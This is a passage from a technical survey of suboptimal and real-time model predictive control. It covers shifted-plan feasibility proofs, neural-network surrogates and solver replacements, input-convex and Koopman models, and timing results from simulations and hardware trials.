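Suppose that the controller holds a feasible plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ with predicted states $x_0,\dots,x_N$, and that the last state lies in a terminal set $\mathcal X_f$. This is a set of permitted states in which a simple, trusted rule $\kappa_f$ always picks a permitted action that keeps the state in the set:

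$$x\in\mathcal X_f\ \Rightarrow\ \kappa_f(x)\in\mathcal U\ \text{ and }\ f(x,\kappa_f(x))\in\mathcal X_f.$$

A feasible plan for the next interval then follows without any optimisation.

1. The controller applies $u_0$ and drops it from the plan. If the model is exact, the plant is now at $x_1$.
2. The remaining actions $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ take the plant through $x_2,\dots,x_N$. The old plan was feasible, so all these states are within the limits.
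3. The plan is now one action short. Because $x_N$ lies in the terminal set, the controller can append $\kappa_f(x_N)$, which is permitted and leads back into the set.

The new plan is feasible and again ends in the terminal set, so the same steps work at every later interval. Designers usually prove recursive feasibility this way.

An invented cooling loop shows why the terminal set matters. Heat warms the water by 1 °C per step, full cooling removes 2 °C per step, and a cooling command takes effect one step late. The water starts at 22 °C with the cooling off, and the limit is 24 °C. A controller that looks only one step ahead leaves the cooling off at 22 °C and at 23 °C, because the temperatures it predicts, 23 °C and 24 °C, are within the limit. At 24 °C, any cooling command takes effect too late to stop the next reading from being 25 °C.

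Suppose the plan has three steps and must end with the water at or below 24 °C and the cooling at half power or more. Half power exactly cancels the heat, so ordering half power at every step keeps the system within these limits indefinitely. From 22 °C, one of the optimal plans is no cooling, then half power twice, with predicted temperatures of 23, 24 and 24 °C. One step later the water is at 23 °C. Adding another half-power command to the remaining two gives a new three-step plan, with 24 °C predicted at every step, which the controller can carry out without running the solver.

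### Why a feasible plan is enough

Those steps work even if the old plan is a poor one. Bemporad, Bernardini and Patrinos (2015), in *A Convex Feasibility Approach to Anytime Model Predictive Control*, prove the result for any feasible plan, without assuming that the model is linear or the limits convex. To make the plant approach a target set, they also constrain the total distance of the predicted states from that set. Each step the plant spends outside the set uses up part of this total, and a new plan may not increase it, so the plant's distance from the set must shrink towards zero. The proof does not use the cost function. If an interval leaves no time for computing, the controller can skip the optimisation and follow the old plan. However, their solver for finding feasible plans handles only linear models and convex limits.

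The idea goes back to *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999). Earlier proofs that an MPC controller is stable, meaning that it brings the plant to its target and holds it there, normally assumed that the solver finds the exact global optimum of a non-convex problem in limited time. The 1999 paper replaced that assumption with milder ones, which *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026) summarises as a feasible starting plan, a cost that falls at every step, and a suitable terminal set and terminal cost.

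The shifted plan has a lower cost than the previous plan because dropping the first action removes its cost $\ell(x_0,u_0)$ from the sum, and designers choose the terminal cost so that appending a new last action doesn't raise the total. To keep the cost falling, the solver only has to return a feasible plan whose cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. If it can't find one, it returns the shifted plan.

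The guarantee about limits carries over to a cooling plant more easily than the guarantee about stability. The stability proofs need a cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and an electricity bill doesn't meet that condition. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) leaves such economic costs to future work. Recursive feasibility, the guarantee about limits, doesn't depend on the cost, so a controller that minimises electricity use can still rely on it.

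### Small disturbances

No plant lands exactly on its predicted state $x_1$, so Allan and colleagues add two errors to the system, a disturbance to the state and a measurement error. They prove that the suboptimal controller tolerates both if they are small enough. The margin comes from the terminal set, where the trusted rule moves states on the edge towards the interior, so a shifted plan that ends slightly off target still ends inside the set.

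This doesn't cover every limit along the way. Allan and colleagues soften the state limits because a disturbance can push the plant into an obstacle that its planned path only just clears. Their theorem guarantees that the controller always has a plan and that the plant settles near its target, but it allows small violations of the softened limits.

Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, had kept the limits as hard constraints. As Allan and colleagues describe it, their result requires that when the state changes slightly, a slight change to the shifted plan is enough to make it feasible again. The fan breaks this condition, because a tiny rise in $s$, the predicted excess with the fan off, can move the nearest feasible speed from 0.25 to 0.667. The problem still has many feasible solutions, but no small correction to the plan reaches one.

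A controller can be robust even if its best plan jumps as the state changes. Allan and colleagues construct a system with one state $x$ and an action between 0 and 1, in which the best first action jumps from 0 to about 0.86 as $x$ rises past 0.66. Their theorem still covers it, because there are no state limits along the way and the shifted plan stays usable after a small disturbance. Robustness depends on whether the plan in reserve is still usable after the disturbance, and some controllers fail this test. Allan and colleagues cite work from 2004 that found nonlinear MPC controllers that are stable with a perfect model but can be destabilised by an arbitrarily small disturbance.

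### One quadratic program per interval

The real-time iteration scheme makes one quadratic approximation per control interval, whereas ordinary SQP repeats the approximation until the plan stops changing. The scheme starts from the shifted plan, linearises the model and the limits around it, solves a single quadratic program, applies the first action and keeps the rest for the next interval. This spreads the optimisation over many intervals while the plant keeps moving. *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (2019) studies the general case, where the solver performs a fixed number of iterations per interval.

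A short calculation shows the kind of assumption that proofs about such schemes need. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the controller's plan and the exact local optimum at interval $k$. Suppose that one iteration multiplies this distance by a factor $q$ below 1. Suppose also that the optimum moves by at most $L\Delta$ when the measured state changes by $\Delta$. Then

$$e_{k+1}\le q\,(e_k+L\Delta),$$

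and the distance eventually settles at or below $qL\Delta/(1-q)$. With $q=0.5$ and an optimum that moves by 0.1 per interval, the plan ends up within 0.1 of the optimum. For this to work, the starting plan must be close enough to the optimum for the iteration to shrink the error, and the optimum must move smoothly with the measurement.

Even then, the bound limits only the size of the error. The plan may still violate a limit, because it satisfies the tangents rather than the limits themselves. The assumptions also fail in the fan example. From a speed of 0.1 with $s$ at 3 °C, full tangent steps lead first to 0.3 and then to switching the fan off. A real-time iteration applies both speeds to the plant and keeps alternating between them while $s$ stays at 3 °C, although a speed of 0.7 would keep the room within its limit.

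Sambharya and colleagues check such a controller before use. One of the two controllers they analyse linearises the model around the current state and solves one quadratic program, much like a real-time iteration. They write the solver's optimality conditions into a larger problem and search a given set of starting states for the worst case. The search can certify how much performance the shortcut loses, whether the loop is stable, and whether the linearised problem will have a solution at every future step. This last property is stronger than recursive feasibility, which guarantees future solutions only if the first problem has one.

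Their approach requires no changes to the controller and extends to a fixed number of linearisations per interval. It does require a known formula for the plant and the solution of a hard non-convex problem. Engineers can solve this problem offline with no deadline, but they must solve it globally because a local search could miss the worst state.

### A racing solver with feasible stopping points

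*Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) changes the solver so that it can stop early with a feasible plan, and uses it to drive 1:28-scale cars around a track. Each iteration of an outer loop computes the derivatives of the model and the limits once. An inner loop then solves a series of quadratic programs with those derivatives frozen, but recalculates the constraint values each time. When the inner loop stops changing the plan, the plan satisfies the model's nonlinear constraints, because no correction remains. The plan may not be optimal, because the derivatives are out of date, and further outer iterations improve it.

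In the fan example, the inner loop starts at a speed of 0.1, where the slope is −10 °C per unit of speed, and keeps that slope throughout. Each correction is therefore one tenth of the current excess, and the speeds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75, 0.675, 0.7125 and so on towards 0.7. Here the frozen slope happens to carry the solver over the hump that traps a solver with up-to-date slopes. If the loop starts at 0.3 instead, the slope is +10, so it slows the fan until it is off. The room is then 3 °C over the limit, and the loop cannot reduce the speed any further.

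The inner loop passes through infeasible speeds such as 0.4 and 0.675 before it settles, so "anytime feasible" applies only to outer iterations. If a deadline cuts off the first inner loop, the controller has no new feasible plan and has to use the shifted one.

For this case, Numerow and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for up to $M$ consecutive solver failures. Their terminal set is a precomputed lap of the track, so every plan must end exactly where the car would be on that lap at that time. The proof has three parts.

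- The car follows its old plan for $M$ steps while disturbances of size at most $\delta$ push it off course. If the model can stretch a difference between two states by a factor of at most $L_x$ per step, and a disturbance enters with a factor of at most $L_w$, the car ends up at most $L_w\delta(1+L_x+\dots+L_x^{M-1})$ from where it should be.
- The new plan continues for another $N-k$ steps, which can stretch this difference by $L_x^{N-k}$.
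- In the last $k$ steps, the car steers back onto the precomputed lap. The proof assumes that it can do so from any state within a distance $\rho$ of the lap. It also assumes that, without disturbances, the car would be within a smaller distance $\sigma$ at that point.

A feasible plan therefore exists after $M$ failures if

$$\delta\le\frac{\rho-\sigma}{L_x^{N-k}\,L_w\,(1+L_x+\dots+L_x^{M-1})}.$$

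With invented values of $L_x=1.1$, $L_w=1$, $N-k=20$ and $\rho-\sigma=10$ cm, the car can tolerate disturbances of 1.5 cm per step through one failure, 0.45 cm through three and 0.09 cm through ten. Numerow and colleagues prove that a suitable $\delta$ exists but do not calculate it for their car.

The guarantee also allows the car to leave the track under disturbance, because the track boundaries are soft constraints. Any violation is at most proportional to the disturbance, and with no disturbance the car stays inside the boundaries. The limits on torque and steering are hard constraints, as is the requirement to end on the precomputed lap.

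In simulation, Numerow and colleagues ran the controller for 10 laps at each of four noise levels, which shifted the car's position by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 cm in each direction. They compared one outer iteration of their solver with a standard real-time iteration and with IPOPT. They then used their solver to drive a real car on a track 46 cm wide, making 30 decisions per second, and later ran the other two solvers on the recorded problems. The car's motor torque and steering response changed with the battery's charge, so the model was never quite right.

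The inner loop converged on 96.0 to 98.2 per cent of the problems. For the rest, the controller used the shifted plan, which worked well in both settings. When the loop converged, it took roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as the real-time iteration, whose plans violated the model's constraints. On the real car's problems, the feasible plans also had objective values 8 to 9 per cent lower. The car completed many consecutive 5.5-second laps. It could not have kept improving on its precomputed lap, because every plan had to end on that lap's schedule.

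### Asking for less at a time

Another way to cope with a short deadline is to make each problem easier. van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, do this by slowing setpoint changes. When the operator changes a setpoint from $\hat v$ to $v$, the governor passes on only a fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining change at each interval. With $\kappa=0.25$, a request to go from 24 °C to 20 °C reaches the controller as 23, 22.25 and then 21.69 °C. Each problem then resembles the last, so the previous solution is a good warm start and the solver needs fewer iterations.

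The governor also tightens the limits by a margin $\Sigma$ and lets the solver stop once its remaining constraint error is no larger than $\Sigma$. If the true limit is 27 °C and the margin is 0.2 °C, the solver uses a limit of 26.8 °C, and an unfinished plan that exceeds it by up to 0.2 °C still meets the true limit. The margin grows when the problem has changed a lot since the last interval and shrinks when it hasn't.

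The solver must also estimate its distance from the optimum, which it has not yet found. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky infer this distance from how much the solution changed in the last round of iterations. If each round multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma<1$, the remaining distance is at most the size of the last change divided by $1/\gamma-1$. With $\gamma=0.5$ it is no larger than the last change, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it may be nine times as large.

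All of this relies on convexity. The model is linear, the cost is a convex quadratic with a unique optimum, and the solver converges to that optimum from any starting point at a known rate. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky say they could adapt the method to solvers that converge only locally. In the fan example, a solver trapped near a speed of 0.25 takes smaller and smaller steps, so the formula would give a small distance to the optimum, although the best speed is 0.45 away. The separate test on constraint error would reject that speed because the room is still 0.5 °C too warm. But the loop would then run until it timed out, without finding the better speed.

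### Networks that replace the solver

A neural network can also replace the solver. Engineers solve many planning problems offline and train the network to map a measured state to a plan. The network has no iterations to interrupt, and its running time is short and nearly constant. It is separate from the surrogate model, and a controller could use both.

Several local optima make the network hard to train. *Non-Convex Model Predictive Control Fast Inference using Context Sensitive Neural Networks* (Lopez-Rojas, Dean-Leon and Ramirez-Amaro) points out that the same state can then have several solutions, and that ordinary networks often give infeasible or poor plans as a result. In the fan example, when $s$ is 2 °C, a local solver may return a speed of either 0.2 or 0.633. If the training data contain each equally often, a network that minimises the average squared error learns their mean,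 0.417, and at that speed the room is 1.17 °C over its limit. Lopez-Rojas and colleagues propose a network that takes the choice between such solutions as an extra input. It generates one candidate plan for each choice, and the controller checks them all against the original problem and picks the best.

In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) check every plan from the network before using it, because the network will sometimes be wrong. The network outputs a whole sequence of actions, which the controller runs through the model once to test whether every predicted state is within its limits and the last one is in the terminal set. If the plan passes and its objective value is no higher than the shifted plan's, the controller uses it. Otherwise it keeps the shifted plan. The shifted-plan argument again proves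 that the limits hold at all times, regardless of how well the network performs, provided there is a feasible plan at the start, a valid terminal set and an exact model.

They tested the method in simulation on a two-state chemical reactor and a ten-state quadcopter that had to avoid a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Network's plan feasible in states not used for training | over 99% | 72% |
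| Runs within limits, network always obeyed | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Runs within limits, plans checked | 100% | 100% |
| Steps at which the controller kept the shifted plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |

In one run, the quadcopter crashed into the wall when it always followed the network's plans. With the check, the controller rejected those plans for three steps and the quadcopter avoided the wall. The reactor's controller fell back on the shifted plan far more often, almost always because that plan had a lower objective value and rarely because the network's plan was unsafe.

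The check cannot make a poor network useful. If it rejects every proposal, the controller follows its old plan and then the trusted rule. This is safe in the model but may be inefficient. Hose and colleagues reduce the number of rejections by training the network on plans made with slightly tightened limits, so that small copying errors do not make its proposals infeasible.

### Computing the safe set in advance

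Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, move most of the work offline. They first compute two polynomials, $\hat V(x)$, which approximates the future cost from state $x$, and $\hat h(x)$, which is negative inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. At run time the controller doesn't plan a sequence at all. It chooses a single action by solving

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \ell(x,u)+\nabla\hat V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla\hat h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\le -a\,\hat h(x),$$

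where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes. The constraint restricts how fast the plant may approach the boundary. Suppose that $\hat h$ is the temperature minus 24 °C and $a$ is 0.2 per minute. At 19 °C the water may warm by up to 1 °C per minute, at 23.5 °C by 0.1 °C per minute, and at 24 °C not at all.

$x$ is fixed when the controller solves this problem, so the problem can be non-convex only in $u$. Olucak and colleagues assume that $f$ is affine in $u$ and the cost quadratic in $u$, which leaves a small convex quadratic program. The number of iterations can be bounded in advance for such programs, unlike for non-convex ones, but the paper does not calculate a bound. They prove that the problem always has a solution when the plant is in the safe set, and that the plant never leaves that set.

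The new method, six-state real-time iteration and full nonlinear MPC all kept within the limits in simulated rotations of a satellite similar to the Hubble telescope. The slowest real-time iterations overran the control interval, but the new method's slowest iterations did not. In another test, the satellite had to avoid pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone, and it did so from all 100 random starting positions.

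The method of Hose and colleagues requires a stored plan and a forward simulation at every step. Safe-by-Design requires neither, but it places more restrictions on the model. Its offline computation requires polynomial dynamics, and its online problem is convex only if the action enters the dynamics linearly. An ordinary ReLU surrogate meets neither condition, so an engineer would have to design the network to meet them or approximate it with polynomials. The precomputed functions are also valid for only one target. The theorem assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, but in the simulations it did so ten times a second. The simulations used the same equations as the controller, so they did not test model error.

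### When the model is a network

Each of these proofs describes a plant that follows the model exactly or departs from it by a limited amount. To apply one to a plant with a learned model, an engineer has to supply that amount, for example as a bound $\bar w$ on the error of every one-step prediction:

$$\|f_{\text{plant}}(x,u)-f_\theta(x,u)\|\le\bar w.$$

Tightening the constraints can then allow for the error. After $k$ steps, the plant can be up to $\bar w(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$ away from the prediction, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can increase the difference between two states. Hose and colleagues use the same sum to allow for errors in the actions. With a one-step error $\bar w$ of 0.2 °C and a horizon of 12 steps, the limit at the last step must be tightened by 0.9 °C if $L$ is 0.8, 2.4 °C if $L$ is 1 and 4.3 °C if $L$ is 1.1.

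Both numbers are hard to obtain for a network. A ReLU network always has a finite $L$, but finding its exact value takes a lot of computation. The easy estimate, the product of every layer's largest gain, is usually far too high. At $L=1.5$ the margin in the example would be 51 °C, and no plan would satisfy the tightened limit.

The bound $\bar w$ is even harder to establish, because it has to hold for every state and action that the controller might reach. Errors on a test set can support a statement about averages or probabilities for similar points, but the optimiser tends to choose points where the network's predictions are too optimistic. Most of the errors of Cao and colleagues' surrogate are within 2.5 °C, but that figure is not a bound, and a one-step error of that size would require a margin of 11.6 °C after 12 steps with $L=0.8$.

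The terminal set raises a similar problem. If an engineer uses the network to confirm that the trusted rule keeps the temperature down, the result is established only for the network. Operators often have better evidence. They may know from experience and from the chillers' rated capacity that running every chiller keeps the water below its limit for any heat load up to a certain level. A terminal set built on that knowledge does not depend on the network, as long as the load stays below that level. The rule of running every chiller can also provide the initial feasible plan that all the proofs need.

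Without a margin, a small prediction error can make the shifted plan infeasible. In the cooling loop, the plan predicts 24 °C for three consecutive steps. If the water is at 24.1 °C after the first, half power holds it there, and the plan is no longer feasible. Hose and colleagues' controller does not recheck its stored plan, because this is unnecessary when the model is exact. If the model is inexact, the controller could reject the network's proposal and fall back on a plan that also breaks the limit. They leave model mismatch to future work.

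The feasibility check uses the same model as the plan, so it cannot reveal such errors beforehand. However, at every interval the controller can compare the new measurement with its last one-step prediction. If the difference exceeds $\bar w$, the assumption behind the proof has failed and the controller can switch to the fallback controller, although the plant may already be over the limit by then.

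## Timing measurements: which methods finish within the control interval

Whether a solver is fast enough depends on the control interval, so the same solver can be suitable for a building and far too slow for a drone. Engineers have tried to meet the deadline by solving the problem exactly when the network is small, restricting the network so that the problem becomes convex, replacing the network with a local approximation while the solver runs, or giving the solver a better starting point.

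### Exact solving with binary variables

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU unit a binary variable $\delta$, which is 1 when the unit is on and passes its input through, and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input $z$ always lies between a negative number $a$ and a positive number $b$, four linear inequalities fix its output $y$:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le z-a(1-\delta),\qquad y\le b\,\delta.$$

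With $\delta=0$, the last inequality forces $y$ to zero. With $\delta=1$, the third forces $y$ down to $z$.

The solver normally avoids trying every combination of zeros and ones by first letting each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an easy convex problem called the linear relaxation. Each output can then lie anywhere in a triangle between the ReLU curve and the straight line that joins its two ends. In the earlier fan example, the relaxation puts the lowest feasible speed at 0.133, because the third unit, which lowers the predicted temperature, may output 0.067 at a speed where its true output is zero.

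The solver then splits the problem on that unit. With the unit off, the speed is at most 0.5, and even the relaxed problem has no feasible speed. With the unit on, the relaxed problem gives 0.7, which is also correct for the original network. Solving these two small convex problems proves that 0.7 is the best speed, whereas a gradient-following solver could stop at 0.25. But each further unit can double the number of splits, and every step of the horizon needs its own copy of every unit.

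Lan measured when exact solves become too slow. The task was to hold a simulated inverted pendulum at a set angle, with limits on its torque, angle and angular velocity and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi ran on a 16-core desktop. The slowest exact solves overran the interval when the network had more than 50 units in a single hidden layer or more than two hidden layers of ten units each. With 50 units, they also overran it when the horizon was longer than two steps. Depth increased solve time more than width did, since four layers of ten units took too long even though one layer of 50 finished in time. This is probably because the bounds $a$ and $b$ get looser from layer to layer, so the relaxation rules out less.

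Lan also solved only the relaxation, without any splits, which took less than 0.1 seconds in every test. The pendulum missed its target angle by more with larger networks, but almost all of that error disappeared when Lan added a cost term to keep the relaxed network output close to its value at the target.

A plan that meets the limits in the relaxation can still break them in the original network, although Lan argues otherwise. In the fan example, a speed of 0.133 satisfies the relaxed limit, but the network's prediction at that speed is 1.67 °C over the limit. Lan's argument would hold if the plan had to meet the limit for every output in the triangle, but the solver only has to find one output that meets it. Lan's comparison measures tracking error and running time, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

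Another method uses software for verifying neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to give such software a planning problem with a strict limit on the next state. The example has one action and looks one step ahead.

### Input-convex networks

The output of an input-convex neural network is a convex function of its inputs. The network uses convex activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, and only non-negative weights on the hidden units. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU keeps it convex. The fan network does not meet these conditions because it has a weight of −25, which bends the curve back down after the hump.

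Such a network can handle an upper limit but not, in general, a lower one. Suppose it predicts a temperature of $22+8\,|u-0.5|$ °C for an action $u$ between 0 and 1. An upper limit of 24 °C allows every action from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a single range. A lower limit of 23 °C allows two separate ranges, up to 0.375 and from 0.625, and a local solver may again end up in the wrong one. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* omits the lower limit. Its tests are set in summer, when extra cooling costs money, and the thermostats have their own minimum settings. According to the paper, this discourages overcooling but does not guarantee a minimum temperature.

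Predicting several steps ahead requires a further condition, because the output of one step becomes an input to the next. If the first step predicts $x_1=u^2$ and the second predicts $x_2=-x_1$, each step is convex in its own input, but $x_2=-u^2$ is not convex in the action $u$. To prevent this, no prediction may fall when an earlier predicted value rises. This is reasonable for temperatures, since a warmer room now usually means a warmer room later. But the networks in the paper also take their earlier predictions of electricity use as inputs. In a cooled building, high consumption now means more cooling and a lower temperature later, and the condition prevents the network from learning that link. The condition does not apply to planned actions. The network receives each action and its negative, both of which are linear, so it can still learn that a change in a thermostat setting lowers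 the temperature.

Restricting the transformer to be convex makes it less accurate. In simulations, its mean squared error was 2.2 times that of an ordinary transformer for an apartment building and 2.6 times for an office building. Most of its temperature predictions remained good. Its predictions of the apartments' electricity use worsened most, explaining 59 per cent of the variation compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary transformer. This affects the electricity bill more than compliance with the limit, because the controller uses predicted electricity use only to calculate cost.

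The paper also tested long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process past readings one after another, whereas a transformer processes them together. All the networks had about 22,000 to 86,000 parameters, and the solver was IPOPT. The average solve times for an eight-hour horizon were as follows.

| Network | Apartments | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Convex transformer | 8.9 s | 20.5 s |
| Ordinary transformer | 184.4 s | 82.7 s |
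| Convex LSTM | 51.5 s | 108.5 s |
| Ordinary LSTM | 35.2 s | 50.2 s |

Even the slowest method took, on average, only about a fifth of the 15-minute control interval. Convexity did not always save time, and the convex LSTM was slower than the ordinary one in both buildings. Convexity had more effect on whether the solver finished within its cap of 300 iterations. In the apartments, the ordinary transformer hit the cap in 100 of 688 solves, and the convex transformer in one. But the ordinary LSTM never hit it, so a non-convex network does not always keep the solver from finishing.

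The upper temperature limit was soft, and every controller exceeded it at times. In the offices, overheating averaged about 0.79 degree-hours per zone with either convex network, 0.80 with the ordinary LSTM and 0.85 with the ordinary transformer, where one degree-hour is one degree too warm for one hour. The differences were larger in the apartments, at 4.1 with the convex networks, 6.0 with the ordinary LSTM and 6.3 with the ordinary transformer, but that building had no mechanical cooling to control. These results all come from simulation, though *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026) mentions an earlier input-convex controller that ran in a real apartment.

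### Koopman models

A Koopman model approaches convexity differently, by adding quantities calculated from the state until the system's behaviour looks linear. Suppose that $x_1$ shrinks to $0.8x_1$ at each step and $x_2$ changes to $0.9x_2+x_1^2$. The square makes this nonlinear. If the model includes $w=x_1^2$ as a third quantity, then $w$ shrinks to $0.64w$, $x_2$ changes to $0.9x_2+w$, and every equation is linear.

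Including the control action $u$ can make the update for $w=x_1^2$ nonlinear. If $x_1$ changes to $0.8x_1+u$, then $w$ changes to $0.64w+1.6x_1u+u^2$. Engineers therefore usually fit a linear model to data and accept some error. The predicted states then depend linearly on the planned actions, so upper and lower limits are both convex, and a quadratic cost gives a quadratic program. The controller calculates the extra quantities, such as $w$, once per interval from the measured state, so they add little to the solver's work.

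Solving with a Koopman model can be much faster than solving nonlinear MPC. *Model predictive traction control system based on the Koopman operator* (2026) reports average solve times of 0.023 ms with a Koopman model and 1.26 ms with nonlinear MPC in preliminary tests on an embedded computer for vehicle control.

The quality of the plans depends on how well the model fits the system. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) tested controllers on simulated seven-joint robot arms. On one arm, with a planning budget of 1 ms, a Koopman controller matched to the arm's behaviour near the target succeeded in every trial, a standard Koopman controller in none, and nonlinear MPC with a neural network in 92 per cent. Ordinary linear MPC also succeeded in every trial, so this test gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate Koopman model.

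### Keeping the network outside the solver

Replacing a physical model with a network does not always make planning faster. Elorza Casas, in *Robust NMPC of Large-Scale Systems and Surrogate Embedding Strategies for NMPC*, found that networks with smooth activation functions had little or no advantage over the physical equations with a local solver. Calculating the network's output and derivatives in separate software often worked better than writing the whole network into the optimisation problem as constraints. A likely reason is that writing it out adds many intermediate variables, which all need sensible starting values.

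*Real-time Neural MPC* (Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration of the separate approach, on a quadrotor. The method calculates the network's output and slopes at every point of the current plan in one batch, which a graphics processor does quickly. The solver then uses the resulting linear approximations to perform a single real-time iteration per interval. The size of the quadratic program doesn't depend on the size of the network, so a larger network slows only the batch calculation.

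Salzmann and colleagues report that, at 50 decisions per second, their method can use networks more than 4,000 times larger than is possible when the network is written directly into the optimisation problem. They measured this on a small embedded computer with a graphics processor. The networks were untrained, with weights set so that the output was always zero, because only the running time mattered. For very small networks the direct method was faster, at 403 decisions per second against 148 on the same computer's main processor.

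The network used in flight had three hidden layers of 32 units and predicted the forces and rotations that the physical model missed. On a circular course at up to 10 metres per second, it cut the average position error by 82 per cent, from 321 to 59 mm. A much simpler learned correction, a Gaussian process with 20 support points, reduced the error to 66 mm on the same course. The network's advantage was clearer on a figure-of-eight at up to 14 metres per second, where its error was 117 mm and the Gaussian process's was 260 mm. When the same network was included in the optimisation problem, the solver took too long and the quadrotor crashed.

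None of this tests whether state limits hold. The quadrotor's problem limited only rotor thrust, which a controller can enforce without a model. The position error measures how closely the quadrotor followed its course, but a controller can follow a course closely and still cross a boundary right beside it. Salzmann and colleagues give average solve times and control frequencies, but no worst-case figures.

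### Hardware trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent hardware tests include better records of failures. In *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled a motorised two-axis mount, of the kind that aims cameras, with a nominal interval of 10 ms. A recurrent network with 96 hidden units forecasts the disturbances over the next 15 steps. The forecasts enter the problem as fixed numbers, so the solver does not have to differentiate the network. The solver performs one real-time iteration on a nonlinear physical model.

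In 28 runs of about 18 seconds each, covering four versions of the controller, the solver never reported a failure and its slowest solve took 4.5 ms. In the version with all the new features, the slowest solve took 2.8 ms, but the control loop overran its 10 ms interval on 100 of 12,588 cycles, or about once every 1.3 seconds. The longest cycle took 44 ms. Besides solving, the loop has to read the sensors, run the network and exchange messages with the motors. The measured loop times exclude writing the log, which happened after the timer stopped.

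The controller kept its motor commands within their bounds, and a final limiter enforced those bounds. Lu and colleagues left the limits on angle and speed out of the optimisation problem. Instead, a separate monitor checked them and could stop the machine. The trials therefore give good evidence about timing and pointing accuracy, but little about planning within state limits.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports a test that includes a state limit, where the controller must keep a spring inside the wrench from being compressed too far and has 1 ms per decision. The exact MPC controller consistently missed this deadline. A neural network that imitated it was fast enough, and the physical wrench stayed within its limits. However, this network replaces the solver, and it learned from plans that used a physical model. Neither the mount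 experiment nor the wrench experiment tests a solver on real hardware that has to respect state limits while it differentiates through a learned model.

### Better starting points

Controllers usually warm-start the solver with the previous plan shifted by one step, which can be a poor starting point after a sudden change. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate to find a better one. The simulated plant is a pressurised water reactor that must follow the electricity grid's demand for 24 hours. The controller plans 144 movements of the control rods, one every ten minutes, and must keep the imbalance in power between the top and bottom halves of the core within hard limits.

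First, a transformer with at most 30,000 parameters replaces the reactor model, which is 100 to 500 times slower. A simple gradient method improves the plan on this surrogate for up to 5 per cent of the computing budget, with penalties in place of hard limits. The solver then starts from this plan and uses the full model and the hard limits. A bad surrogate can waste time, but it can't make the final plan look feasible when the full model predicts a violation.

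Beja-Battais and colleagues tested last-minute changes to the demand schedule or the objective and counted how often the resulting plans broke the limits in the full model.

| Starting plan | Before full-model iterations | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rod movement | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Previous plan, new schedule | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Previous plan, new objective | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Network that imitates optimal plans | 50% | 0% | 0% |
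| Plan from the surrogate (5% of budget) | 35% | 5% | 0% |

The final plan has to come from the full model because more than a third of the surrogate's plans broke a limit when checked against the full model (first column). Some of these violations may come from the soft penalties or the short search rather than from errors in the surrogate, but an operator who applied the plans directly would have faced the same violations whatever the cause.

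After five iterations, the surrogate's plans met the limits no better than some of the alternatives, but they had an advantage in cost. When the schedule changed, starting from the surrogate's plan gave a median cost after five iterations that was 91 per cent lower than starting from no rod movement, compared with 31 per cent lower for starting from the previous plan. In the worst run, the cost was 15 per cent higher than starting from no rod movement with the surrogate's plan, and 265 per cent higher with the previous plan. The results depended heavily on the quality of the surrogate, as two simpler kinds of network, limited to the same size, gave starting points that were worse than no rod movement.

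The full budget of 20 iterations takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, but the reactor's control interval is ten minutes, so only about ten iterations fit. In these tests, ten iterations were enough to meet the limits from every starting point, but they left little time to spare.

In *Rollout Then Optimize*, Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues (2025) start from a DRL policy. Their controller simulates what the policy would do over the next 40 steps, using a physical model of a small quadcopter, and then corrects the whole plan with a single Newton step, which solves a linear approximation of the optimality conditions. They prove that if the policy's actions differ from the optimal ones by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the corrected plan's excess cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ would cut the bound to a quarter. The proof assumes exact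 second derivatives, but the simulations use an approximation, with which they expect slower convergence.

The policy had one hidden layer of 128 units, and the tests ran on a laptop with a 20 ms control interval. The correction cut the policy's violation score, which averages how far the quadcopter exceeded its limits, from about 0.15 to 0.02. Solving the quadratic program fully gave a score of zero in all three simulations.

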